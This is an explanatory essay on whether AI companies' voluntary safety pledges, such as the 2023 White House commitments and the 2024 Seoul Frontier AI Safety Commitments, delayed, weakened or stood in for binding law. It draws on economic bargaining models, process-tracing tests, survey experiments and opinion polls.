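# Whether voluntary AI industry safety commitments displaced binding regulation

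## What voluntary commitments are and what it would mean for them to displace law

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have publicly promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities before release and to withhold any model whose risks they cannot reduce. Over the same period, legislatures in the United States, Europe and elsewhere have debated laws on the same matters. Some of those laws passed, others stalled, and some governments have preferred to wait. People disagree about whether the companies' promises contributed to these delays.

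A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise about its own conduct, which no authority can enforce as a promise. A court might punish a company that deceived its customers or investors with such a promise, but it would be enforcing the law on deception. Binding regulation is a legal duty backed by an authority that can investigate, fine or forbid.

### The promises and the laws

The best-known early promises date from July 2023, when seven companies made eight commitments to the White House on testing, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined that September. The signatories said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*).

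Other promises come out of international summits. The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies had signed, according to the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Mistral AI of France, Samsung of South Korea, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates.

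*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in full by AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes". It defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. Most of the substance falls under the outcome on managing risk. Each company promises to assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, as appropriate, before and during training. It also promises to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explain how it will keep risks below them. If it cannot, it promises in the extreme case "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The remaining paragraphs cover accountability inside the company and openness towards outsiders, except for information whose release would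 increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a disproportionate degree.

Each signatory also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The company chooses its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and may later change its approach if it explains the change publicly. The text provides for no inspector or penalty. Four more companies joined afterwards, making twenty in total. Twelve of them had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Of the other eight, six had published nothing, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had issued a framework for AI that runs on devices, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that more than half of the frameworks date from 2025,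 so the Seoul deadline probably prompted some companies to write one.

These frameworks, also known as scaling policies, are a company's published rules on which safeguards it must have before it builds or releases more capable models. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea and set out its view in a September 2023 post, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and a month later it reworded the post because some readers feared it would seem to recommend scaling policies as a substitute for regulation.

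Binding law can have much the same content as voluntary commitments. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a large frontier developer must write a framework, publish it and comply with it, so a company that ignores its own rules now breaks a statute. Turning a voluntary practice into a legal duty is called codification. Cooperation with a state body, however, can still be voluntary. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares the European Union's AI Act, under which authorities can withdraw a system that breaks the rules, with the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models but cannot compel a company to disclose anything, change a model or hold back a release.

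Nobody quoted in the UK government's Seoul release presented the pledges as a replacement for law. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led an international scientific report on AI safety, said that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to xAI, thought that they helped to lay the foundation for domestic regulation. But supporters' hopes are weak evidence of the pledges' effect, because a promise can slow a law even if the people who made or praised the promise sincerely want that law.

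### Displacement, delay, weakening and gap-filling

A voluntary commitment displaces law when it causes lawmakers to drop, delay or weaken a law they would otherwise have adopted. This is hard to establish, mainly because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened in the same country and years without the commitment. Showing that companies made a promise and no law followed is not enough, since most bills fail anyway.

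Suppose a parliament is about to vote on a bill requiring public inspectors to test every new frontier model before release, and a majority supports it. The leading companies then voluntarily promise to let inspectors test their models, and the bill's sponsors decide they have what they wanted and withdraw it. If the bill would have passed without the promise, this is the plainest form of displacement, because a voluntary commitment prevented a binding law.

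Voluntary commitments can also displace law by delaying it, which is harder to see because the law does arrive. If a minister asks parliament to give the companies' promise a two-year trial, the trial runs over, and parliament passes the same bill three years late, every model released in between escapes the inspection the bill would have required. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, an article in the *Review of Economic Studies* on how company self-regulation interacts with public regulation and consumer boycotts, presents a model in which the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative expense but also leads to delays.

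Voluntary commitments can weaken a law without delaying it. For example, parliament might vote on schedule, but on a bill that members have rewritten to let inspectors enter only with the company's consent, arguing that companies have already promised to give it. A count of statutes would record this as a success for regulation, so the evidence has to come from comparing the bill's successive drafts. A late or weak law is not enough to show displacement, because an election can delay a bill and a committee can weaken one for reasons unrelated to any promise.

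Gap-filling is the reverse of displacement, because the promise adds something where there would have been nothing. Suppose this time that the majority opposes the bill. The minister knows it will lose, so she asks the companies for a promise, which is all she can get. To an outside observer, the result looks the same as when the bill was withdrawn, since there is a promise and no law, but here the law had no chance of passing.

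Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, drew this distinction for pollution. Earlier economists had treated voluntary agreements as a cheap way to head off threatened regulation. Lyon and Maxwell's model allows for agreements that governments use as weak tools when political opposition rules out a tax. Inaraja Vera (2025), in *Voluntary Regulation*, a study of American government programmes outside AI, recommends that policymakers consider voluntary measures where mandatory ones are politically unlikely to pass.

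A promise can begin by filling a gap in the law and later become an obstacle to legislation. Suppose the minister's stopgap is still in place four years later, after an election has produced a majority for the bill, and the new members hear that the promise is already dealing with the problem. Knowing why a government first sought a promise therefore does not establish what effect the promise had later.

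A finding of displacement also would not settle whether the public was worse off. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* reports that scholars who use the older term "crowding out" have observed that self-regulation can leave society better off by reducing transaction costs. They note that the benefit may be smaller than a law would have brought and depends on companies keeping their promises. It is hard to check whether AI companies do so. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve company frameworks against 65 weighted criteria and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to determine whether the company had kept them.

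Climate policy is the usual comparison because climate researchers have named a similar worry. Mitigation deterrence is the concern that the prospect of some other climate measure leads governments and companies to cut emissions less, or later.

### Four tests

Nobody can rerun a country's politics without the voluntary commitment, so a claim of displacement has to rest on evidence from inside each case and on comparisons between cases. Political scientists call the work inside a single case process tracing. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, classifies evidence by whether a hypothesis must pass a test to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it. A murder suspect must have been in town that night, but being there doesn't prove guilt. Being caught with the smoking gun strongly implicates a suspect, but not having it doesn't clear one, who may have thrown it away.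 Much evidence is of neither kind and only makes a hypothesis slightly more or less credible, which Collier calls a straw in the wind. He warns against applying the categories rigidly, since the weight of a clue depends on what the investigator already knows.

One test of displacement is whether officials, or a bill's opponents, cited the voluntary commitments as a reason not to legislate. This is the easiest test to run, because politicians explain themselves in public. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) contains a small example. The magazine asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the agreements reached in Seoul that day "speak for themselves".

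When a government tells a journalist that it has not legislated because companies have already agreed to act, the reply is only weak evidence of displacement. The government may be holding back because it fears losing investment, because a powerful ally objects, or because its own party is split, and the companies' promises are an easier reason to give in public. *Taking Terminology and Timing Seriously* (Blatter, 2012) counts actors' own accounts of their motives, which it calls "confessions", among the most useful evidence in process tracing, but recommends combining them with reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. A private memo in which a minister shelves a finished draft because the companies have signed would be much stronger evidence than a press statement. Silence does not rule displacement out, since a legislator who has lost interest in a bill seldom announces why.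 When a bill's opponents cite the promises in debate, this shows that the promises served as an argument, but not whether they changed any votes.

**Live proposal.** One test of displacement is whether a bill had a real chance of passing, and whether that chance fell after the commitment was made. The first part is close to a necessary condition, because a commitment cannot displace a law that would never have been adopted. Sponsors, committee votes and the government's position help show whether a bill had a real chance. If no bill ever came near a majority, the commitment is better described as gap-filling.

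Voluntary commitments may displace a law even if nobody has drafted a bill, because companies can act early enough that nobody does. Economists say that these firms "preempt" regulation, but "forestall" is clearer because in American law federal preemption means a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same matter. Companies have a motive to forestall a law when they perceive a legislative threat, meaning a chance that one will pass if they do nothing. A claim of displacement without a bill therefore needs other evidence of the threat, such as a consultation paper or a manifesto pledge.

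The second half of the test concerns timing, which can mislead in both directions. A bill may lose support the month after a promise because of an election or lobbying campaign that same month. Companies also tend to promise most when a law looks most likely, so promises can coincide with successful bills even if each promise weakened its bill slightly.

Voluntary commitments could displace law by reducing **demand** for it. An experimenter can test this by telling a randomly chosen group of participants about the companies' promise, then comparing their support for legislation with that of participants who weren't told. Because the groups are chosen at random, a difference between them is good evidence that the information changed opinions. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, did this for environmental programmes with voters, activists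 and government officials. Fairly modest company programmes reduced support for stricter rules in all three groups, but only when nearly every firm in the industry had joined.

Answers in an experiment are only indirect evidence of how a legislature will vote. Polls taken before and after a real promise are closer to events, but they have no control group, so a scandal or a new product could explain a change in opinion. A company's announcement could also increase support for regulation by alerting people to a problem they had not thought needed a law. Displacement can happen without any fall in public demand, if a minister accepts the companies' word while most voters still want legislation.

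Comparing governments that received the same promises can help test whether those promises displaced law. The Seoul commitments suit this test unusually well because the same companies made them to everyone at once. If one government went on to pass a law and another did not, promises of this kind do not always block legislation. They could still have prevented a law in a country where the decision was already close. Blatter makes the general point that one cause can have different effects depending on what else is present.

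The comparison also cannot show how much the promises contributed to the outcome in any one place. To isolate the effect of a cause by comparing cases, as Blatter describes the method, a researcher needs cases that differ strongly in that cause and are alike in everything else that might matter. Governments after Seoul were nearly the opposite, since they all had the promises but differed in their parties, their constitutions and the size of their AI industries. The comparison can still show that something besides the promises drove the difference in outcomes.

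Rival explanations can be compatible and can even work together, a point Collier adopts in a 2019 addendum to his article. Lobbying is the obvious case in AI policy. A lobbyist who wants a bill dropped may well tell an undecided legislator that the companies have already promised to do what it requires. If the legislator then votes no, the lobbying and the promise both contributed, and the question becomes whether the same lobbyist would have won without the promise.

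## How a company promise can forestall a law

A legislator who drops a bill because companies have promised to act is making a trade. Economists have modelled such trades since the 1990s, mostly in cases involving pollution. Their models leave out much of politics, but they show what each side must want and believe for a promise to stop a law.

### A bargain under the threat of a law

In the simplest case, a regulator wants a company to pollute less. She can ask the legislature for a law, which passes with some probability, or she can accept a voluntary cut from the company and leave the legislature alone. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli 1997, published in a journal in 1998 as *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*) shows that, with a single company, some agreement always leaves both sides better off than they could expect to be if the regulator sought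 a law. A higher probability of a law generally brings a deeper voluntary cut. If the probability is high enough, the cut can reach the level that is best for society, but it may not.

An example with invented numbers shows how the bargain works for AI. Suppose a law on safety testing would cost a company 100, provide safety benefits worth 200 to the public, and pass with probability 0.3. If the company does nothing, it expects to lose 0.3 × 100 = 30, so it will pay up to 30 to remove the threat. The public expects 0.3 × 200 = 60 from waiting for the vote. Now suppose the company promises, in place of the law, to spend 30 on tests of its own design that are worth 70 to the public. If it keeps the promise, the public gets 70 instead of an expected 60, and the company pays no more than it expected to lose.

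Whether the trade benefits the public depends heavily on how often the company keeps its word. If it does so nine times in ten, the promise is worth 63, compared with 60 for waiting. If it does so half the time, the promise is worth only 35. The break-even point is 60/70, or about 86 per cent. These figures count only safety. If society also counts the company's costs, waiting is worth 0.3 × (200 − 100) = 30 and a promise that the company keeps is worth 70 − 30 = 40, so the break-even point falls to 75 per cent.

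Officials who take compliance for granted will compare 70 for the promise with 60 for the bill, drop the bill and believe they have gained 10. If the true compliance rate is one in two, they have lost 25. The loss is hard to notice afterwards because the bill had a 70 per cent chance of failing anyway, and nobody can show that it would have passed.

Suppose an election then raises the chance of a law to 0.6. The company now expects to lose 60, so it will spend up to that much on a promise. But waiting for the law is now worth 120 to the public, so the old promise, worth 70, no longer justifies dropping the bill, even with perfect compliance. If doubling the spending on testing doubled the benefit, the company could offer a promise worth 140. A bargain would again be possible, and the public would again break even at 86 per cent compliance. If the extra 30 of spending bought only another 40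 of benefit, the best offer would be worth 110, and officials should press on with the bill.

When several companies are involved, one that promises nothing still benefits if the others' promises forestall a law. Segerson and Miceli found that this free riding can make an agreement less likely, but it need not prevent one. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that must meet a joint target or face a tax on emissions, and found that a sub-group of companies still has a reason to take part. However, partial membership may do less to reduce public demand for a law, since Malhotra and colleagues found an effect in their experiments only when nearly every company had joined.

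### Promises that nobody can enforce

So far the chance that the company keeps its promise has been an assumption of the model. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, derived it from the company's own interests. His model has a regulator who wants what is best for society, a polluting company, and a Congress that is open to lobbying. The regulator and the company agree on a target. If the company misses it, the regulator cannot impose a fine and can only ask Congress to pass the law after all.

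The company therefore complies only if

C(B) ≤ δ × [C(L) + x(L)]

Here C(B) is the cost of meeting the promised target B, C(L) is the cost of obeying the law L that Congress would pass, and x(L) is what the company would spend on lobbying to soften that law. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the company gives to later costs. A company that cares little about later costs has a low δ, so the regulator's threat has little effect on it.

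In the testing example, a company that breaks its promise faces a 0.3 probability that a law will pass later. With δ at 0.9, the expected punishment is 0.9 × 30 = 27, so the company will not keep a promise that costs it 30. If the regulator has only a 50% chance of discovering the breach, the expected punishment falls to 13.5.

In Glachant's model, the company will sign any agreement, however strict. An easy target costs less to meet than the law would, and the company can sign up to a hard one, ignore it and still gain from the delay in legislation. It also has an incentive to pretend that it will comply, because the regulator cannot see how heavily it discounts the future. A company's signature on a demanding pledge is therefore poor evidence that it intends to comply. The regulator often does best to set the target so low that even the most impatient company would find it worth meeting.

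Lobbying gives the company a reason to accept a voluntary agreement, but it also weakens the threat that would make the company keep it. In Glachant's model, the legislator weighs public welfare against campaign contributions. With his illustrative cost curve, a legislator who gives the two equal weight passes a law requiring half of the ideal cut in pollution, and the company spends as much on contributions as on the cut. If the company were certain to keep its word, it would accept a voluntary target of up to about 71 per cent of the ideal, because an agreement also spares it the contributions. Both sides would then do better than under the law. But the law is also the punishment for breaking the agreement, and a weaker law deters less. A company that gives future costs less than half the weight of present ones would not keep any promise at least as strict as that law.

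In the published version, *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements* (2007), Glachant concluded that unenforceable agreements can improve on legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither the company nor the regulator discounts the future heavily. A legislature easily swayed by lobbying is therefore one reason to accept a company's promise, but only if the company is patient.

### Citizens who must pay to organise

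Bills usually need somebody to campaign for them, which takes money and time. In the model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), companies move first, restraining themselves just enough that citizens decide entering politics isn't worth the money and time. The paper also examines data on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and finds that companies cut their releases when the threat grew.

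Suppose a testing law worth 200 to citizens has no chance without a campaign, which would cost them 45 and succeed with probability 0.3. The campaign's expected benefit is 0.3 × 200 = 60, so they run it. If the company first introduces safeguards worth 50, the law would add only 150, and the expected benefit falls to 0.3 × 150 = 45, which no longer exceeds the cost. The citizens don't campaign, nobody drafts a bill, and the company has forestalled the law by providing a quarter of its benefit.

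On these numbers the citizens are better off, since they receive 50 at no cost instead of an expected 15. Lyon argued more generally in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), an article in the magazine *Regulation*, that the public is unlikely to suffer, because citizens who find the voluntary effort inadequate can still use the resources they saved to campaign later. But the expected safety benefit has fallen from 60 to 50. The citizens gain overall only because they have saved the cost of campaigning, so the outcome is worse for anyone who cares mainly about safety.

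The argument also holds only if the company's restraint lasts. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, assume that the voluntary step is a sunk investment that the company cannot reverse. This is roughly true of a new chimney filter but much less true of a pledge to test next year's model. If the company lets its safeguards lapse once the campaign ends, the citizens have no protection until they pay 45 to organise again.

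In Lyon and Maxwell's model, from the same paper, a greater threat of a law does not always bring a bigger promise. If a campaign costs a tenth of what the full law is worth to the campaigners, a company facing a 15 per cent chance of a law forestalls it by doing a third of what the law would require. At 30 per cent it would have to do two-thirds, which would cost more than the expected cost of the law, so it does nothing and waits for the vote. It also does nothing at 60 per cent. At 80 per cent the law is so likely that the company prefers to do seven-eighths of the work voluntarily.

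Companies are also unsure how much their opponents would have to spend, and Lyon and Maxwell found that this uncertainty can lead companies to promise more. They offer this as an explanation for why some American companies cut greenhouse gas emissions even though the government had flatly rejected mandatory limits. A weak threat of legislation therefore doesn't prove that an AI company had some other motive for its promise.

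### Waiting for the other side to move

Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* adds time to the bargain, as well as activists who can boycott the company. It models the contest as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out hoping the other will give way. The regulator has a reason to wait because she saves the administrative cost of a public rule if the company regulates itself, and the company has one because restraint is expensive. So the mere possibility of a company promise can delay regulation before the company makes one.

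Delay can easily lose the public more than it saves in administration. If the testing law's benefit of 200 came as 20 a year over ten years, with a fixed end date, a two-year wait would lose the public 40. If the regulator saved 5 in inspectors' salaries, the net loss would be 35, even if the company then did everything the law would have required.

Whether activists or companies gain from the possibility of self-regulation depends on whether the regulator is active. Without an active regulator, companies restrain themselves to avoid or end boycotts, so activists benefit and companies lose. With one, companies restrain themselves to forestall public rules, so companies benefit and activists lose. In an earlier version of the paper, boycotts make self-regulation more likely when there is no regulator and public regulation more likely when there is one. According to the published article, these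 predictions are consistent with activism and self-regulation being more common in the United States, while public regulation remains more common in Europe.

### When the law has no chance

All these models begin with a law that might pass. The gap-filling model that Lyon and Maxwell published in 2000 also covers what a government does if the law fails. Companies first decide how much to do on their own. The regulator then decides whether to propose a pollution tax, which is less likely to pass the more it would cost the industry. If the legislature rejects the tax, the regulator instead offers a voluntary programme that subsidises companies that adopt cleaner technology.

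In early 1993 the Clinton administration floated several energy taxes. The National Association of Manufacturers helped organise a coalition of 1,400 lobbies against them, and by June the White House, facing defeat in the Senate, had withdrawn its proposal. That October the administration published a Climate Change Action Plan built on voluntary programmes and subsidies, including 200 million dollars a year for energy-efficient technology. Lyon and Maxwell interviewed current and former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency, none of whom mentioned a regulatory threat as important in creating voluntary programmes. All said that the agency typically used them where it had no legal authority to do more. Johnson & Johnson joined several of the programmes, mainly for the free technical help and information.

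The tax was defeated before the voluntary plan existed, so companies' participation in the plan cannot have caused the defeat, and the plan filled the gap left by the tax. But the expectation of such a plan can still harm later bills. Lyon points out in *Regulation* that an industry has more reason to fight a bill if it expects a friendly programme after the bill's defeat. In the testing example, defeating the law saves the company 100. If the company expects government help worth 10 to follow, defeat is worth 110, so it will spend more on lobbying. It also has less reason to restrain itself beforehand. A programme that follows a bill's defeat may therefore have contributed to that defeat if companies expected the programme.

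### When forestalling helps the public

A company's promise should be compared with the law that might actually have passed, weighted by its chance of passing, because nearly every promise looks bad next to an ideal law and good next to no law. Forestalling a law does the most good when the likely law is weak or clumsy, fighting over legislation is expensive, and the company has a lasting reason to keep its promise.

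Whether a voluntary agreement benefits the public also depends on who negotiates on the public's behalf. Hansen (1997) warned that such agreements could raise the industry's costs and reduce social welfare. In his model, as Glachant describes it, the company negotiates with a politically biased regulator, and they can reach a deal that suits them both. Giving the legislature an effective veto reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

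A company's early promise can also weaken a later agreement. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2011) models a company that can act on its own before the regulator does. This improves welfare if the regulator's only tool is a mandatory rule, but reduces it if she goes on to negotiate a voluntary agreement, because the company's early action has already weakened the legislative threat that gives her leverage. An AI company that publishes its own safety rules shortly before a government asks the industry for commitments may weaken the government's leverage in the same way.

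Several assumptions behind these verdicts are doubtful for AI, including the assumption that everyone knows the size of the harm. Misjudging the harm would not change the comparison between the promise and the law if it affected both equally, but a company tends to write its promise around the dangers it already recognises. If the law's inspectors would have found others, the promise is worth less than officials think. This matters less for pollution, because scientists have often measured a chemical's effects before anyone bargains over it.

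Another doubtful assumption is that outsiders can observe compliance. In Glachant's model, the regulator may not know whether a company intends to comply, but she later finds out whether it did. Much AI safety work happens inside the company, and Stelling and colleagues found many of the published commitments too vague for an outsider to check. Wang and colleagues have tried to measure compliance with the White House pledges, but a regulator who learns of a breach only through such research, or never, can make only a weak threat of legislation.

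The models also assume that technology stays the same. In the testing example, the law is worth 200 whenever it passes. If AI models become more dangerous and the same law is worth 400 two years later, waiting is worth 120 even if the probability of passage is still 0.3, which makes it better than a promise still worth 70. Voluntary safeguards can also help a law pass, though. Lyon's article notes that a company that meets a standard voluntarily gives regulators credible evidence that others could meet it at modest cost, which may encourage regulators to require it.

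### Promises in a race between developers

Uncertainty about harm can also be an argument for promises. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) starts from the problem that regulators must set rules before anyone knows how risky a technology is, because by the time they know, it may be too late to control it.

In Han and colleagues' game, two companies race through a series of development steps towards a large prize. At each step a company can take safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skip them and risk a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. With the values used for most of the results, a company that skips precautions moves 1.5 times as fast. If both companies take precautions, each earns 51 per step on average. If the risk of disaster is 60 per cent, a company that skips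 precautions while its rival takes them can expect about 61, so each has a reason to skip them. If both do, each gets about 31.

The dilemma arises only when the risk is between about 33 and 78 per cent. When the risk is higher, companies choose safety on their own. When it is lower, both companies earn more by hurrying, and Han and colleagues count precautions as a waste. Punishing every company that skips precautions can therefore do harm when the risk is low, especially if punishment is cheap and effective.

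Their alternative is to let companies choose. Two companies may agree to take precautions, and one that signs and then cheats suffers a penalty that slows it down. The other signatory can impose the penalty, which also slows its own progress, or an institution such as the European Union can. A company that refuses to sign faces no penalty. Han and colleagues then simulated a population of 100 players who tended to copy the strategies that earned most. When the risk was low, most players declined to sign and raced ahead. At moderate risk, the most successful strategy was to sign, take precautions only with other signatories, and punish cheats. Refusing to sign brought little advantage, since signatories dropped their own precautions when they faced a company that refused. At high risk, players took precautions without any agreement. Voluntary agreements thus produced the outcome Han and colleagues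 wanted at every level of risk, without anyone having to estimate the risk beforehand.

The result depends on how efficient punishment is. When it was inefficient, some players signed and then cheated. Han and colleagues conclude that signatories need an effective way to punish violators, perhaps through their public reputation. They also suggest legal contracts, but an agreement that a court or public institution enforces is closer to binding regulation with an opt-out than to the unenforceable Seoul commitments. The model also has no legislature, so it cannot show whether signing would make a law less likely.

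Its measure of social benefit is also narrow, because it includes the winnings a careless company loses in a disaster but no harm to anyone else. Hurrying therefore counts as good for society at a 30 per cent chance of disaster, where two careless companies each earn about 54 per step and two careful ones each earn 51. Even modest harm to people outside the race would cancel that gain of 3 and shrink the range of risks at which companies should be free to skip precautions.

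## What experiments and earlier industries show

In the bargaining models, a company's promise weakens someone's support for a law. Survey researchers have tested this assumption on environmental and labour issues, where companies have made promises for decades.

### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

In experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, modest company programmes lowered support for stricter rules among voters, activists and officials. The experiments covered six environmental issues, including a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink. The researchers reached activists through the bird-conservation society Audubon, and surveyed officials in a pilot for CivicPulse, a panel of American local officials. The result fits the model of Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, in which partial self-restraint by companies is enough to forestall a campaign for regulation.

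For AI, the results for activists and officials probably matter more than the result for voters. Participants in an experiment all hear about the promise, but most voters never do. If news of a pledge cut support for a law by 10 percentage points among people who heard it, and one voter in ten heard it, national support would fall by one point. Officials who work on AI have usually heard of the pledges, so the same effect would reach most of them. But officials answering a survey have no party leader or donor to satisfy, and local officials don't write national law.

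The effects were strongest when every company in an industry joined, so it matters which companies count as part of the AI industry. The first White House signatories included most of the best-known American developers, so it would have been fair to tell a legislator that "the leading companies" had agreed. But if the industry includes everyone able to release a capable model, the pledges have never come close to covering it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, did not sign the Seoul commitments.

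A company that refuses to sign is therefore useful to a bill's sponsors, who can point out that a law would bind it and a pledge doesn't. The same finding gives signatories a reason to recruit the last few holdouts, since a pledge's political value seems to rise as it nears full membership. A government that convenes the companies and presses them all to sign does this recruiting for them.

David Dana and Janice Nadler got a different result in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*. In two studies, they found that support for legislation can increase after companies announce a politically contested practice, such as sustainable forestry or selling cage-free eggs, though the effect depended on the participant's politics. The American Bar Foundation's *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility*, which describes the wider project, gives the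 example of whether McDonald's customers become more willing to support a ban on cages after the company drops eggs from caged hens. Dana and Nadler suggest that legislators might use corporate endorsements in their own campaigns to inform the public.

The two sets of experiments may disagree because they paired the companies' action with different laws. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require everyone to do what some companies had already done, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went much further than the companies had. A company that already sells only cage-free eggs is evidence that a ban on other eggs is practical, while a company that has trimmed its packaging gives people a reason to think a total ban is excessive.

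If that explanation is right, AI pledges could help laws that match them and hurt stricter ones. California's Senate Bill 53 requires roughly what companies promised at Seoul, while a bill that let inspectors forbid a release would go much further. Pledges could then raise support for regulation in general and still steer legislators towards the weaker kind, displacing binding rules by weakening them. Nobody has tested this directly. A direct test would need to vary both the promise and the strictness of the law in the same study.

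Swiss evidence suggests that credibility also matters. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) describes a survey experiment with 1,564 people, timed to a national referendum on how Swiss companies behave in other countries. About 60 per cent initially supported state intervention. Corporate self-regulation lowered that support, but only credible initiatives lowered it substantially. The referendum proposal, which would have made companies liable for certain harms abroad, won 50.7 per cent of the popular vote in November 2020 but failed because most cantons rejected it. A modest fall in support could plausibly matter in a vote that close, although the result alone can't show that company initiatives caused one.

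### The experiment that nobody has run on AI

As of October 2026, no published survey experiment appears to have told people about AI companies' safety pledges and then measured their support for a law. In the closest study, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans messages that presented AI's effects on the environment as either positive or negative. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidising the adoption of AI. A short text can therefore shift opinion on AI regulation. But the messages didn't mention companies restraining themselves, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how much pledges would shift opinion.

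A larger experiment compared government rules with self-regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each respondent chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This method, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects the choice.

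People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. They chose proposals that gave authority to government only roughly 3 points more often than those that gave it to companies. Americans, Britons, Chinese and Germans preferred government, Indians and South Africans had no clear preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation. For AI in the workplace, respondents as a whole had no clear preference either way.

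If the two effects add up, people would choose a company-run scheme that puts safety first about 9 points more often than a government scheme that puts innovation first. Voluntary commitments could therefore displace regulation, because citizens who mainly want safety, and care only a little about who provides it, might accept a company's promise if they believed it. However, the survey described self-regulation in the abstract and gave respondents no information about whether companies keep their promises.

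In the same survey, people who saw AI as risky were more likely to support regulation, but trust in technology firms had no significant association with support. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports that high trust in AI itself may reduce support for government intervention. This evidence suggests that a pledge would do little to reduce demand for a law by making a company look decent, but could do more by making the technology seem safer. These are correlations, so people's views on regulation could also be shaping what they say about risk.

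### Polls on voluntary and mandatory rules

In the absence of an experiment, polls can at least show whether demand for binding regulation collapsed after the first White House commitments. It had not collapsed in August 2023, a few weeks later. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported a YouGov survey for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a new think tank, in which American voters preferred federal regulation to self-regulation by technology companies. Some 82 per cent did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, and 56 per cent supported a federal agency to do so, against 14 per cent who did not.

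Question wording and response options affect such figures considerably. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 American adults by the polling company Verasight on 18 and 19 June 2026. It found that 89 per cent supported "requiring AI companies to publicly disclose" safety-test results for their most powerful systems. The same share supported independent review before deployment, and 80 per cent wanted the federal government to have authority to block a system found to pose a risk. The disclosure question offered two degrees of support and two of opposition, with no option for the undecided. A question about who should generally have the final say in a dispute over safety did allow "not sure", and 35 per cent chose it, while 49 per cent chose the government and 16 per cent the companies. The government still led the companies by three to one, but about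 a third of the public had no settled view that a company's promise would need to overturn, and either side might persuade them.

Verasight also asked about the regulations that AI companies have proposed for their own industry. Nine per cent of respondents thought the proposals were designed primarily to protect the public, while 43 per cent thought they were mainly for the companies' benefit. Only credible initiatives had much effect in the Swiss experiment, which suggests that this suspicion should limit how far pledges can lower public demand for regulation. However, the question was about proposed rules, and people may judge a company's promises about its own conduct differently.

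A Quinnipiac University poll came out at the start of October 2026, just after President Trump and technology executives agreed voluntary safety measures at the White House. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a vast majority favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety benchmarks. The Egyptian news site Elbalad, in *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, reported that 86 per cent supported this even if it slowed development. Of those polled, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Thirty per cent wanted to pause the development of powerful systems until their safety could be assessed, 47 per cent wanted to slow it down, and 14 per cent wanted to continue at the current speed. A poll published so soon after the agreement can't show whether it changed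 anyone's mind, since pollsters usually need several days to collect answers.

Voters do not necessarily see company responsibility and government regulation as alternatives. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reported that, of 1,002 registered voters interviewed in May, 54 per cent thought the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI and 51 per cent said the same of the federal government. The two figures add up to more than 100, so some voters must have given both answers. These voters can welcome a company's pledge without wanting a law any less. The poll also found that 77 per cent thought it extremely or very urgent for the government to act.

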